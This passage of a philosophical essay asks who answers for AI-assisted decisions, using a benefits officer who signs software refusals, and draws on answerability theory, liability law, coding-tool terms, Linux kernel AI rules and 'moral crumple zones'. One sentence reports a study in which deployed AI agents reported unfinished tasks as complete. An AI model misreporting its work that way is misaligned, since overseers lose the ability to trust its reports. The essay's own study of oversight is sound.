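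Kiener describes this as an inference to the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, "not a knockdown argument." Its weakest point is the step from Gardner's parent to the driver. The parent didn't do what she had reason to do, whereas the driver took every precaution that anyone could expect of him. Kiener therefore has to treat the bad outcome as a different sort of failure, a mismatch between what the precautions were meant to achieve and what happened. A critic could reply that the driver owes the dead child's parents kindness, as anyone close to a death does, but no justification. Kiener points out that parents who already know that the driver took care are still entitled to hear it from him. If they could expect only kindness, a passenger in the cab could provide it just as well.

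Kiener thinks that if everyone knows the driver wasn't at fault, he need only say that he tried his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough. A person can therefore be answerable for a harm that a machine helped to cause without being able to explain how the machine works. If Kiener is right, a signer can't avoid the claimant's questions just by pointing out that nobody understands the software.

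### Whether the signer meets both parts of the condition

The wrong refusal required both the software's proposal and the officer's signature. Kiener counts contributing to a harm as enough to meet the first part, so the officer meets it. The size of her contribution may affect how strong her obligation to answer is and whether the claimant should approach her first, but not whether she is answerable, because in his view answerability doesn't come in degrees.

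He also follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, where more people means smaller slices. If the agency made a second officer sign every refusal, it might catch more errors, but the first officer would still owe the claimant the same answer as before.

Kiener treats a cause that was only a backup differently. He imagines an automated car that speeds up because of a glitch in its user's settings. If the settings hadn't made it speed up, a fault in the developer's backup system would have. Only the user is answerable, because the backup system was never triggered. This helps with an office where, by Jiang and Naumov's definition, the officer isn't responsible for a refusal because held files go through automatically after a week. On Kiener's view, she is answerable if she signs the refusal, even though it would have gone through anyway. If she holds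 the file and the timer issues the refusal, she can truthfully say that she didn't refuse the claim, and the claimant should question whoever set the timer.

The second part of the condition, the obligation, is harder to settle. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares an obligation to guard against the harms its use normally risks. People also have more specific obligations, which depend on their role and the skills one can expect of them. The user of an automated car, for example, must stay alert enough to take over. The officer seems to have an obligation of this kind, because the agency supposedly requires her signature to prevent wrong refusals.

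But an agency can't give someone an obligation merely by writing it into a job description. Telling an officer to guard against wrong refusals when she can neither see the claimant's documents nor hold a file is like telling a bus passenger to guard against collisions. This officer could choose which files to read, hold any that looked odd and tell someone that the pace was too fast, and her obligation extends only that far. She therefore meets Kiener's condition, but with a narrower obligation than her managers are likely to claim. She doesn't meet it for harms outside her role, such as the supplier leaking the claimant's bank details.

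Many other people also meet it. For a crash involving an automated car, Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users. In the benefits office, the list would include the supplier's engineers, whoever bought the system and the manager who chose 400. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and that this leads to a dilemma. Questioning everyone who is answerable isn't practical, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

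The signer is easy to single out because her name is the easiest to find, but Kiener's remarks about degrees of responsibility suggest a fairer method. A tribunal could start by questioning whoever contributed most, then question others until it understands what happened. In this case it would probably question the manager before the officer. Kiener would also leave open whether anyone deserves blame until the answers reveal a fault.

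### When others controlled the precautions

David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. As Kiener describes his view, a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement. In that case, she either still endorses her reason for acting afterwards, or it makes sense for her to revisit her decision and change how she decides in future. The driver never saw any reason to hit a pedestrian, and he has nothing to change about how he decides.

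Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, report a further objection from Shoemaker, that a person is answerable for a harm only if they had access to the reasons against causing it. Access requires both the ability to respond to those reasons and an opportunity to do so in the situation. The officer can recognise a good claim when she reads one. But the evidence that this claim was good was in documents she hadn't opened, so she had no opportunity to respond to it.

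Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) ends by defending strict answerability against the charge that the term contradicts itself. Kiener grants that answerability requires an opportunity, but he distinguishes two kinds. One arises at the moment of acting, as when a driver sees a child in the road and can brake. The other arises earlier, when the driver can check his brakes, get enough sleep and choose a safe speed. Taking these precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons against hitting a child, so the driver had an opportunity even if the child appeared too late for him to brake.

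The reply suits a driver because he controls many of the precautions. In the benefits office other people controlled most of them:

| Precaution against a wrong refusal | Who controlled it | What the officer can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing enough time for each file | The manager | Whether she objected to the pace |
| Showing the claimant's documents on the screen | The agency and the supplier | Whether she asked for them |
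| Testing the software on old claims | The agency and the supplier | Whether she asked for the results |
| Choosing which files to read | The officer | How she chose |
| Holding a doubtful file | The officer | Why she did or didn't hold it |

Baum and colleagues write that wherever a person has an obligation to guard against a harm, she also has the earlier kind of opportunity. That doesn't follow for an employee, because an employer can impose the obligation and keep control of the precautions. One could then say that her obligation covers only the precautions she controlled. Or one could say that she has the whole obligation but lacks the opportunity to fulfil it, in which case Shoemaker's objection succeeds. Either way, she has to answer for how she chose her files, why she trusted the score and what she told her manager, but not for the mistake in the employer's record.

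Shoemaker could accept all of that, because these things reflect the signer's judgement and she could decide differently next time. Most signers usually have something they could change, so his dispute with Kiener matters less for them than for the lorry driver, who has nothing to change.

Some signers control nothing about the decision. A temporary worker on her first morning might see only a claim number and a button marked "approve", and not know that she may refuse. She can tell the claimant what was on the screen, and she may well be sorry. But Kiener himself distinguishes an answerable person, who explains the good she saw in acting as she did, from an eyewitness, who gives a detached report. The temporary worker is much closer to an eyewitness, because the only relevant thing she chose was to take the job.

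### What the claimant can demand

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) that discussions of responsibility tend to concentrate on the person who acts and neglect the person affected, to whom the agent must answer. In his view, a user who can't explain a decision she took with AI fails as an agent because she doesn't know what she is doing. Aristotle listed ignorance of one's instrument among the ways a person can act in ignorance. She also fails the person affected, who can rightly demand her reasons. One of Coeckelbergh's examples is a banker who can't say why an AI system recommended refusing someone credit.

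He doesn't demand complete explanations, because people don't give them to one another. Someone explaining a decision selects what the other person wants and needs to know, and the software only has to be transparent enough for a person to do that. He recommends asking the people affected what kind of explanation they need. The claimant probably doesn't care how the software weighs its variables. If she learns that it counted income from a particular employer in a particular month, she can reply that she never worked there.

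An apology from the officer wouldn't tell the claimant the grounds for the agency's decision, and she can't contest it properly without knowing them. A short answer from the lorry driver may be enough partly because nobody decided anything about the child, so the parents have no decision to contest. Assuring the claimant that someone took care over her file would be worse than apologising, because nobody did. At most, the officer could truthfully say that she took some care over her day's work as a whole.

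The claimant may still want the apology, and it should come from the officer herself, for the same reason that the parents are entitled to hear from the driver. The apology acknowledges that the officer played a part in the claimant losing her income. But someone else has to give the reasons for the refusal, and someone has to correct it.

Baum and colleagues argue that the person affected by a decision keeps her right to an answer even when nobody can supply the reasons for it. The person who owes the answer can still try to justify or excuse what she did, deny that the system caused the harm, or show that her role didn't require her to guard against harm of that kind. If none of these is possible, she can acknowledge what happened or apologise. Baum and colleagues are correct that the claimant is still owed an answer, because otherwise an agency could avoid every question by buying software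 that nobody understands. However, it could avoid them almost as easily if an apology always counted as a full answer. When nobody can give reasons for a refusal, the agency ought to have the claim decided again by someone who can give them.

Even a good explanation may come too late. Coeckelbergh mentions military systems and high-frequency trading, where decisions are so fast and numerous that "the 'Why?' always comes too late", and asks whether society should allow so much automation there. A benefits agency can usually reverse a refusal and pay what it owes, so asking why is still worthwhile, though it helps a claimant less if her landlord has evicted her in the meantime.

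### When relying on the software is defensible

The least convincing part of the officer's answer was that the second system had scored the file as safe. That is a good reason to sign only if she had grounds to trust the score.

Trusting someone else's judgement isn't a fault in itself, and Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends it as rational. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, writes that Hardwig was struck by how many things he believed without evidence. Hardwig could imagine gathering the evidence for some of them, but his time and intellect were too limited to do it for all. He accepted that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, but thought she could still gain knowledge that way.

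People who rely on an expert usually assume the expert has looked at the evidence. A hospital manager who approves an operation on a surgeon's advice, for example, is relying on someone who examined the patient. But when the officer relies on a score, perhaps nobody has examined the file, so she needs evidence that scores like this one are usually right. She can defend her reliance if she knows the system's track record and where it is unreliable, and if an independent check supports the proposal.

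A track record should come from people rereading a sample of decisions, not from counting appeals, because most people never appeal. The officer could build one herself by choosing her 37 files a day at random. After 20 working days she would have read 740. If she had found no errors, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 4 decisions in every 1,000 were wrong. If she instead reads the files that look riskiest, she'll probably catch more errors, but she'll learn less about the files she signs unread.

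The second AI system is supposed to be the independent check. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong, and that the second system spots 90% of errors when it doesn't share their cause. If it shared none of the causes, it would catch 18 and miss 2. But if 10 of the 20 came from false entries in employers' records that both systems read, it would miss all 10 and catch 9 of the others, so 11 wrong refusals would reach the officer with a reassuring score. The claimant's file was one of these, and its score showed only that both systems had accepted the same false record.

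The officer also needs to know which files the software handles badly. If the agency had told her that the software often goes wrong when a refusal depends on one employer's record, she could have read those files and left the others unread. After that warning, she couldn't defend signing such a refusal unread by saying she trusted the system. The funder's official is better off in this respect because she knows what Lean leaves unchecked.

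Even if the software has a good track record, the officer can defend only her practice of signing such files unread. The claimant might reply that 11 wrong refusals in 1,000 are too many. The officer can't settle that, because someone more senior either decided how many errors the office would tolerate or failed to think about it. If the agency measured the error rate and never told her, the agency may be able to defend relying on the software, but she can't, because she didn't know how often it was wrong.

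### Answering for rules set in advance

Signing each decision becomes even less realistic when an AI system takes many small actions on its own. Baum and colleagues describe a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her professional correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every message would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. She might also not notice that, over a week, the agent had declined meetings mostly with students who need supervision, which she would never have wanted. Each refusal may look reasonable on its own, because her calendar was full or the request came late.

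One proposal is that the person the agent works for, called the principal, should set its rules before it acts. She writes down what it should pursue, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to a human. Afterwards she inspects what it did, looks for patterns and revises the rules. If the agent then neglects a student, the student can ask whether the principal's rules protected supervision as her role required, and whether she inspected often enough to notice the pattern. Nobody needs to ask whether she foresaw that particular refusal.

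On their account, setting and maintaining such rules is how the principal fulfils her obligation to guard against harm. They add that she must really inspect and revise, and that she shouldn't use an agent that she can't oversee. When something goes wrong, who answers depends on where it went wrong:

| What happened | Who answers | Whether blame may follow |
|---|---|---|
| The rules were adequate and she inspected properly, but harm occurred | The principal | No |
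| She wrote poor rules, or neglected to inspect or revise them | The principal | Yes, unless she has an excuse |
| She did her part, but the system couldn't apply her rules or didn't follow them | The provider | Possibly, though it may be a malfunction with no clear fault |

The principal and the provider may both be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues consider this manageable, because somebody only has to decide whom to question first. They leave aside cases with several principals, several interacting agents, or an institution as the principal. That excludes the benefits office as it stands, where the manager, the buyer and the supplier each set part of the arrangement on behalf of an agency.

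The agency could still borrow the idea by making one named person responsible for the software's rules. One rule might send the officer every refusal that depends on a single employer's record and let the others through without her signature. If no more than 40 such files arrived each day, she could spend 12 minutes on each. She would probably have found the false income and could have told the claimant why she refused or granted the claim. The person who set the rules, unlike the officer, could properly explain why nobody read the other files.

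That person would need time and power too. Baum and colleagues concede that a principal without support will fail at such demanding work, and that her employer's policies may dictate part of what she writes. She also depends on accurate records, and they cite a study in which some deployed agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. They think current systems probably don't yet meet the conditions for this kind of oversight, and that organisations should wait where the risks are high and oversight depends on those conditions.

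They also warn of an "illusion of control", in which written rules, inspection records and revision histories can make it look as though a person is in charge when nobody is. Their framework is meant to make this illusion easier to detect, but they admit that the framework can't prevent it. For instance, the benefits agency could ask the officer to sign the supplier's rulebook once a year instead of signing 400 claims a day. If she couldn't understand or change the rules, she still couldn't justify her signature, which would now cover every claim.

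## Testing whether agreeing in advance makes the signer's liability fair

The agency might try to end the argument over blame by adding a line to the officer's contract: "I accept full responsibility for every decision released under my name." If a wrong refusal then went out, her managers could point out that she had known the terms and taken the job. People who guarantee a friend's loan are bound by their agreement, but they agree only to pay, whereas the agency wants the officer to accept blame and discipline as well. Philosophers have discussed whether anyone can agree to that, mainly in the case of a military commander.

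### The commander's blank check

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept most of Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons, including his premise that someone must be responsible for the deaths in a war. But they think he missed the possibility that a president or general could accept responsibility in advance for everything the weapons do, including acts nobody could have predicted. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because a blank check shows who signed it but leaves the amount open.

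They use "responsibility" to mean liability to blame and punishment, which might be loss of rank, a fine or prison. The commander would have to accept this liability to hold the post, and in return would get the prestige of high office and praise for anything the weapons did well.

They compare the signer's advance agreement with medical consent, where a person who agrees to take part in research takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. They also compare it with a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job, even if nobody can show that she caused it.

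Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating in that both blame a person who may have done nothing to cause the harm. They think informed consent distinguishes the two, because other people choose a scapegoat, whereas the commander volunteers. So someone who signs under duress isn't liable, and they suggest that whoever forced her would be responsible instead.

Champagne and Tonkens' best practical argument is that a commander who could go to prison for a massacre will want thorough tests before anyone uses the weapons, and that if nobody is willing to sign, the army shouldn't use them at all. A cynic might reply that the army would find a new signer after each disaster, but Champagne and Tonkens expect fewer people to volunteer as the disasters mount up. That may be true of generals, but a benefits agency can probably always find someone who will sign because they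 need the job.

The comparisons are also weaker than they look. A patient who consents to an operation gives up her own complaint if a known risk occurs despite competent treatment. She doesn't become blameworthy for the complication, and she can't give up anyone else's complaint. Likewise, the signer can't give up the complaint of the benefits claimant, who never agreed to anything. The captain can train her officers, question them and remove them from duty, so she usually has some control over the conduct she is blamed for.

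### Kiener's two dilemmas

Kiener's first objection is that nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to it. Blame, unlike sadness or disappointment, attributes a fault to someone. Taking a risk that turns out badly isn't enough to put someone at fault, because the risk may have been worth taking.

Suppose the commander tested the weapons and gave sound orders, but one weapon still killed soldiers who were surrendering. She isn't at fault, so she doesn't deserve blame, and her earlier declaration can't change that. Kiener compares this to hating someone merely because he has declared that he deserves hatred. If she skipped the tests, she is at fault, and people can blame her even if she signed nothing. So the agreement either fails to make her blameworthy or isn't needed. Kiener thinks the same is true of criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender as well as imposing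 a burden.

Cases in which no one is at fault may also be rarer than the debate suggests. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap AI creates in war comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. If so, there is usually a fault for investigators to find, but they have a reason to stop looking when a volunteer has already accepted the blame.

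Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the law sometimes imposes strict liability, convicting people without proof of fault. Kiener accepts that his first objection doesn't apply to strict liability, but he thinks the usual arguments for it don't fit the commander. Strict liability offences are mostly minor regulatory ones that carry little stigma, whereas she would be answering for war crimes. Strict liability also tends to place the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, but a commander uses the weapons to protect her soldiers and serve her country.

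Kiener argues that her agreement doesn't make up for this, even though she could have turned down the post. She couldn't foresee what she would become liable for, and she had only one chance to refuse. Once she takes command, she has no more choice than anyone else under strict liability. It would be fairer for the army to let her decide case by case whether to accept liability, but she might then decline and leave nobody liable. Kiener's second dilemma is that the liability is fair only if she has real freedom to refuse it, but that freedom reopens the gap.

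The second dilemma is less convincing than the first. The gap reopens only if the army uses the weapons without her signature, and Champagne and Tonkens say the army shouldn't. Under a rule of "no signature, no mission", she could refuse freely and every mission would have a liable person. But she still wouldn't know what she was accepting, and by the reasoning of the first dilemma, it would still be wrong to blame her if she had taken every reasonable care.

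### Agreeing to answer

Kiener thinks people can take responsibility, in the sense of answerability, by declaring it. They then owe the people harmed an explanation, and perhaps also an apology, follow-up and steps to prevent a repeat.

Kiener bases this on the philosopher David Owens's view that promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. If you promise to help me move house, I can hold you to it or release you. Kiener argues that people who have suffered harm have a similar interest. They want to be owed an explanation, not merely given one, because the obligation acknowledges that their harm was more than bad luck or an insurance matter. Being able to insist on the explanation or waive it also gives them a say in what happens next.

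The declaration can also come after the harm. A supplier's engineer could write to the claimant a month after the refusal and promise to find out what went wrong. Kiener limits such declarations to people involved in developing or using the system. If someone with no connection to her case claimed responsibility for it, the claimant might reasonably feel insulted or suspect that he was protecting somebody else.

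One objection is that the declaration is redundant. If the claimant badly needs an explanation and the engineer can easily give one, perhaps he ought to give it anyway. Kiener replies that need alone doesn't create a debt to a particular person, and that nobody can properly apologise for something he isn't responsible for. If strict answerability is correct, the officer already owes an answer, so her declaration adds less. It can still give the claimant one person to ask when a dozen people contributed, and make a vague duty specific, such as by committing the officer to write to the claimant by Friday.

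Kiener concedes that people may not volunteer, but he thinks they sometimes have a duty to, when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility. An employer can also make answerability a condition of certain jobs. He considers this fairer than imposing liability in advance, because someone who has to answer gets a hearing and isn't just blamed. But answerability doesn't make anyone liable to punishment, and it doesn't compensate the claimant.

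In the benefits office, such a condition would be fair if it covered only what the officer can answer for, such as how she chose which files to read. The agency would also have to decide how it may use her explanation. If it disciplines her for admitting that she read only 37 files, her agreement to answer becomes an agreement to be liable, and the next officer will be less candid.

### When the signer is an employee

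Champagne and Tonkens imagine someone at the top of a hierarchy who understands the risk and wants the position. The officer, however, first sees the liability clause in a contract on her first day, or in an email after ten years in the job. Needing a wage isn't duress, and most terms of employment are fair even though people need jobs. But her agreement is weak evidence that the terms are fair if her only alternative was to look for work elsewhere.

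The officer's freedom to refuse each signature would matter more than her earlier freedom to refuse the job. If she held back every file she hadn't properly read, she would hold back 360 of the 400 each day. An agency that says she may always refuse should be able to show what happened to the last officer who refused that many.

It also matters whether the agency pays her for taking on the risk. Suppose it fines her £50 for each wrong refusal that comes to light. If 100 of her 400 daily decisions are refusals, 2% of those are wrong and half of the errors surface, she pays about £50 a day, or £11,000 over 220 working days. Her salary would have to be £11,000 higher to cover this. If it is the same as before the clause, she is taking on the risk without compensation. An agency willing to pay the extra £11,000 could instead drop the fines and give the money to the claimants it had wrongly refused.

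The fast pace benefits the agency and the supplier rather than the officer. The agency would need ten officers to read every file, so it saves nine salaries, and the supplier is paid for the software that makes this possible. One of the usual arguments for strict liability is that liability should follow the benefit, which would place it on the agency and the supplier. Kiener's objection about the commander applies even more strongly to the officer, who doesn't get the prestige that a commander does.

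The agency and the supplier can also bear the cost more easily, because they can spread it over thousands of decisions or insure against it, while one large claim could ruin the officer. If an insurer charges more for decisions made in 72 seconds, the higher premium is paid by someone who can change the pace.

Liability agreed in advance is easier to defend for an independent engineer who certifies that a building is safe. She sets her own fee, carries insurance and can turn down the work if the owner won't show her the drawings. Her agreement counts for more because she can negotiate these terms. She can also review the building, so if she certifies a dangerous one, there is a good chance she was at fault.

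### Compensation without a blameworthy signer

The claimant needs her money whether or not the officer did anything wrong. A tribunal that reverses the refusal can usually order the agency to pay what it owes without deciding who was at fault. Further losses, such as the cost of an eviction, are harder to recover because she may have to sue, and courts are often reluctant to allow claims against public bodies over careless benefit decisions.

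Private employers usually have to compensate people for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. This vicarious liability is strict, so an employer must pay even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. However, in English law the injured person generally has to show that the employee committed a legal wrong, which gives them a reason to argue that the signer was negligent. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, so a signer can be legally negligent without being very blameworthy, but the signer may not appreciate the difference. The injured person can avoid accusing the signer by suing the employer for its own negligence in setting the pace of work.

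Even if the employer pays the damages, the signer may have to reimburse it. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver had negligently injured his father, who worked for the same company. The company was vicariously liable, and its insurers paid. They then sued the driver in the company's name, and the House of Lords held that he had to reimburse it. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. An employee who signs for decisions made by machines should therefore ask for a written promise that neither her employer nor its insurer will recover the money from her.

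Product liability depends even less on the signer's conduct. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

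Suppose a hospital buys software that recommends doses, a pharmacist approves 400 of them a day, and a defect in the software leads to an overdose that injures a patient. Under the directive, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the manufacturer owes the patient just as much despite the pharmacist's approval. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract either. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

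The directive also gives a legal answer to Matthias's problem with learning machines. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and according to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to behave unexpectedly remains liable for the harm this causes. The manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states can restrict this defence.

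None of this would help the benefits claimant much. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover someone who has only lost income, so she would have to rely on an appeal or national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

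### Terms of service for coding tools

Software companies already ask customers to accept nearly open-ended liability in advance. Cursor, an AI coding tool, has a feature that runs code without manual review. Under Cursor's terms, anyone who enables the feature accepts sole responsibility for its effects, including system outages, lost data and security vulnerabilities.

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared terms like these with the instructions for the same products. They archived 121 documents (107 of them distinct), including documentation for four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine steps, from assigning a task to putting the finished code into use. For each step, they noted who may act, who acts, who must check, who bears the consequences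 and what record remains.

Most of the terms make users responsible for evaluating what the tool produces. Cursor's terms require this for every suggestion, but Cursor also documents a product that can assess the risk of a proposed change and approve it. A person sets the criteria and the highest acceptable risk once, and the software then evaluates each change and records any approval. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a human. As Farrag and Saber point out, this doesn't contradict the terms, because a user can remain responsible for a task she delegates. But the resulting approval looks like one based on a person's judgement, so it can't show whether the user evaluated anything.

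In September 2026 GitHub announced that administrators could let its own AI reviewer give approvals too, though this setting is off by default. GitHub's cloud agent can't approve or merge its own work, and neither can the person who asked for a change approve it. By default, a person must also click a button before certain automated processes run on the agent's code. The button can't prevent ritual review, because a person can click it without reading the code.

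In the documents they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show a user had carried out the duty to check. GitHub's audit log keeps an entry for a submitted review for 180 days, but the documented fields don't show what the reviewer assessed, or whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented. They conclude that after seven months nobody could tell from the published record who had endorsed a change. This probably overstates the problem, because GitHub also shows approvals on the change's own page, where they remain after 180 days. But that page doesn't show what the approver read or understood either.

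A missing record matters for advance agreements because, without one, a careful signer looks the same as a careless one. Suppose a developer spends an hour reviewing a change, approves it, and misses a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. She has a good defence but may have no evidence for it. Her employer could fix this by recording which files she opened and asking her to write a sentence on what she checked. Such records can be faked, and a developer in a hurry might paste the same sentence every time, but a forum could at least question her about it.

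The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and it covers what companies publish rather than what developers do. Farrag and Saber chose the tools for their prominence and found no case in which a missing record harmed anyone. Later readers refuted five of their eight specific claims that the documentation lacked something. The claim about missing records wasn't among those eight, and a second reader checked it against the tools' pages, but it is the same kind of claim and could also be wrong.

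In these agreements, "the user" is also usually a company. The terms divide responsibility between the supplier and that company, but don't settle what the company may do to the developer who clicked. A manager who cites them against the developer is relying on an agreement the developer may never have seen.

### Rules that require a human to answer

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long required a person to sign each contribution with a line that begins "Signed-off-by". The line refers to a short certificate, which the Android Open Source Project reproduces in its copy of the kernel's instructions. The signer certifies that she wrote the code or otherwise has the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. By itself, the certificate requires her to give her name and state truthfully where the code came from, which she could do without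 understanding the code.

The kernel's developers have since added rules about AI. Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, proposed guidance based on a consensus at their 2025 Maintainers Summit. The resulting policy, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, bars AI agents from adding the sign-off. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, add her own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

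The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* goes further by requiring contributors to understand, and "be able to defend", everything they submit. Anyone who can't do that should not submit the code. The maintainers, who decide what enters the kernel, may ask a contributor to explain the code until they are satisfied that she understands it, and may reject it if she can't.

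The kernel's rules require the signer to review the code and provide a forum that can test whether she did before the code takes effect. They are fairer to her than the officer's contract because she can usually decline to submit code she doesn't understand without leaving anyone short of money. An employee whose company expects her to submit AI-written code every week has less freedom than a volunteer, but the maintainers can still reject the code without penalising her.

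The rules may work less well in practice. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that they shipped with Linux 7.0, after a promise to put something in writing but no commitment to enforce it. The rules also ask contributors to label AI-assisted work with an "Assisted-by" line. According to Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, at least one maintainer was removing these lines before accepting code. Corbet was circulating a proposal to replace the AI model's name with "LLM", because the developer who wrote it thought naming models gave software companies free advertising. Another developer suggested recording whether the AI had helped with the design, the code or the tests. That would be more useful to a maintainer, who could then ask the signer about those parts.

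Medical journals have a similar problem with people who lend their names to papers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the research, help to draft the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Being accountable means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity. Since 2023 the committee has also said that a chatbot can't be an author, because it can't be responsible for the work, and that human authors should carefully review whatever AI produces.

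Under these rules, someone who only approved the final version isn't an author, yet approving the final version is all that the benefits officer does. The fourth condition is also an agreement made in advance, but it is closer to Kiener's taking of answerability than to accepting blame for every error, because the author promises only to help get questions answered. The rules are weak on enforcement, because the committee lets the authors decide who among them qualifies, and an editor seldom finds out who read the paper unless something goes wrong.

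| Rule | What the human must do | Who can test whether she did it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's terms | Evaluate what the tool suggests | Her employer, if it keeps its own records |
| Linux kernel policy | Review the code, understand it and be able to defend it | A maintainer, before accepting the code |
| Medical journal editors' rules | Contribute, draft or revise, approve, and help resolve questions | Co-authors, and an editor if someone raises a concern |

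If the benefits agency adopted the kernel's rule, the officer would sign only the 40 decisions a day that she could defend and leave the other 360 unsigned. Her manager would have to either hire more officers or issue some decisions without a personal signature and tell those claimants that nobody had reviewed them.

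## Recognising when the signer takes the blame for others

If the benefits agency disciplines its officer over the wrong refusal while her manager and the software supplier face no consequences, she has taken the blame for a failure that other people controlled. This can be hard to recognise, partly because she did sign and may have made mistakes of her own.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology rather than the person.

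One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off water that the plant needed for cooling. The reactor shut down and backup systems started, as designed. But the backup water could not get through because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and jammed open, which let cooling water drain away.

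The operators could start and stop pumps, but they knew only what the control room showed them. It had no indicator for the valve that was wrongly closed and no direct measure of the cooling water level, which they had to infer from a different tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

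Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The Associated Press blamed the operators in the first paragraph of its report and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Even the president's commission, which described systemic problems at the plant, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account leaves out the managers, who had ignored filters that kept clogging and had told staff to cut corners on valve tests to save money.

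Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. A pilot should respond by lowering the nose, but one of the junior pilots pulled it up.

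These pilots had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since they had enough height and time to recover. But the cockpit misled them. When the angle of the wings to the airflow became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but whenever a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls that the other was pushing the opposite way.

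French investigators named several causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the pilots' training. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish thinks regulation also shifts blame towards pilots. An American rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when software does most of the flying. American guidance treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot can be called faulty. Her argument explains well how rules can allocate blame before an accident, but it explains less about Flight 447, a French flight outside American airspace.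 The guidance she cites was also written for small aeroplanes. In 2022, after her paper appeared, Air France and Airbus went on trial in Paris for involuntary manslaughter, so a court also considered whether the companies were responsible.

### Why it differs from scapegoating

Scapegoating is usually deliberate, but Elish's crumple zone can form by accident, because the design of the system, the rules and the news coverage all direct attention to the same person. She also stresses that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. An agency can stop scapegoating by replacing a dishonest manager, but if the officer still has 72 seconds to review a case and must still sign, an honest manager will probably end up blaming the officer too.

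The operator does not always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had typed commands quickly and in the wrong order, and the machine then showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The press blamed the computer. Elish points to several differences from her main cases. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, except from patients who felt pain. The machine had also plainly failed to do what its designers intended.

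By these criteria, the benefits officer is likely to take the blame for others. Her name is known the day the mistake is discovered, long before anyone has examined the software. She could have opened the file, so she looks less helpless than the technicians. The software applied the rules as its designers intended, but the employer's record it used was false.

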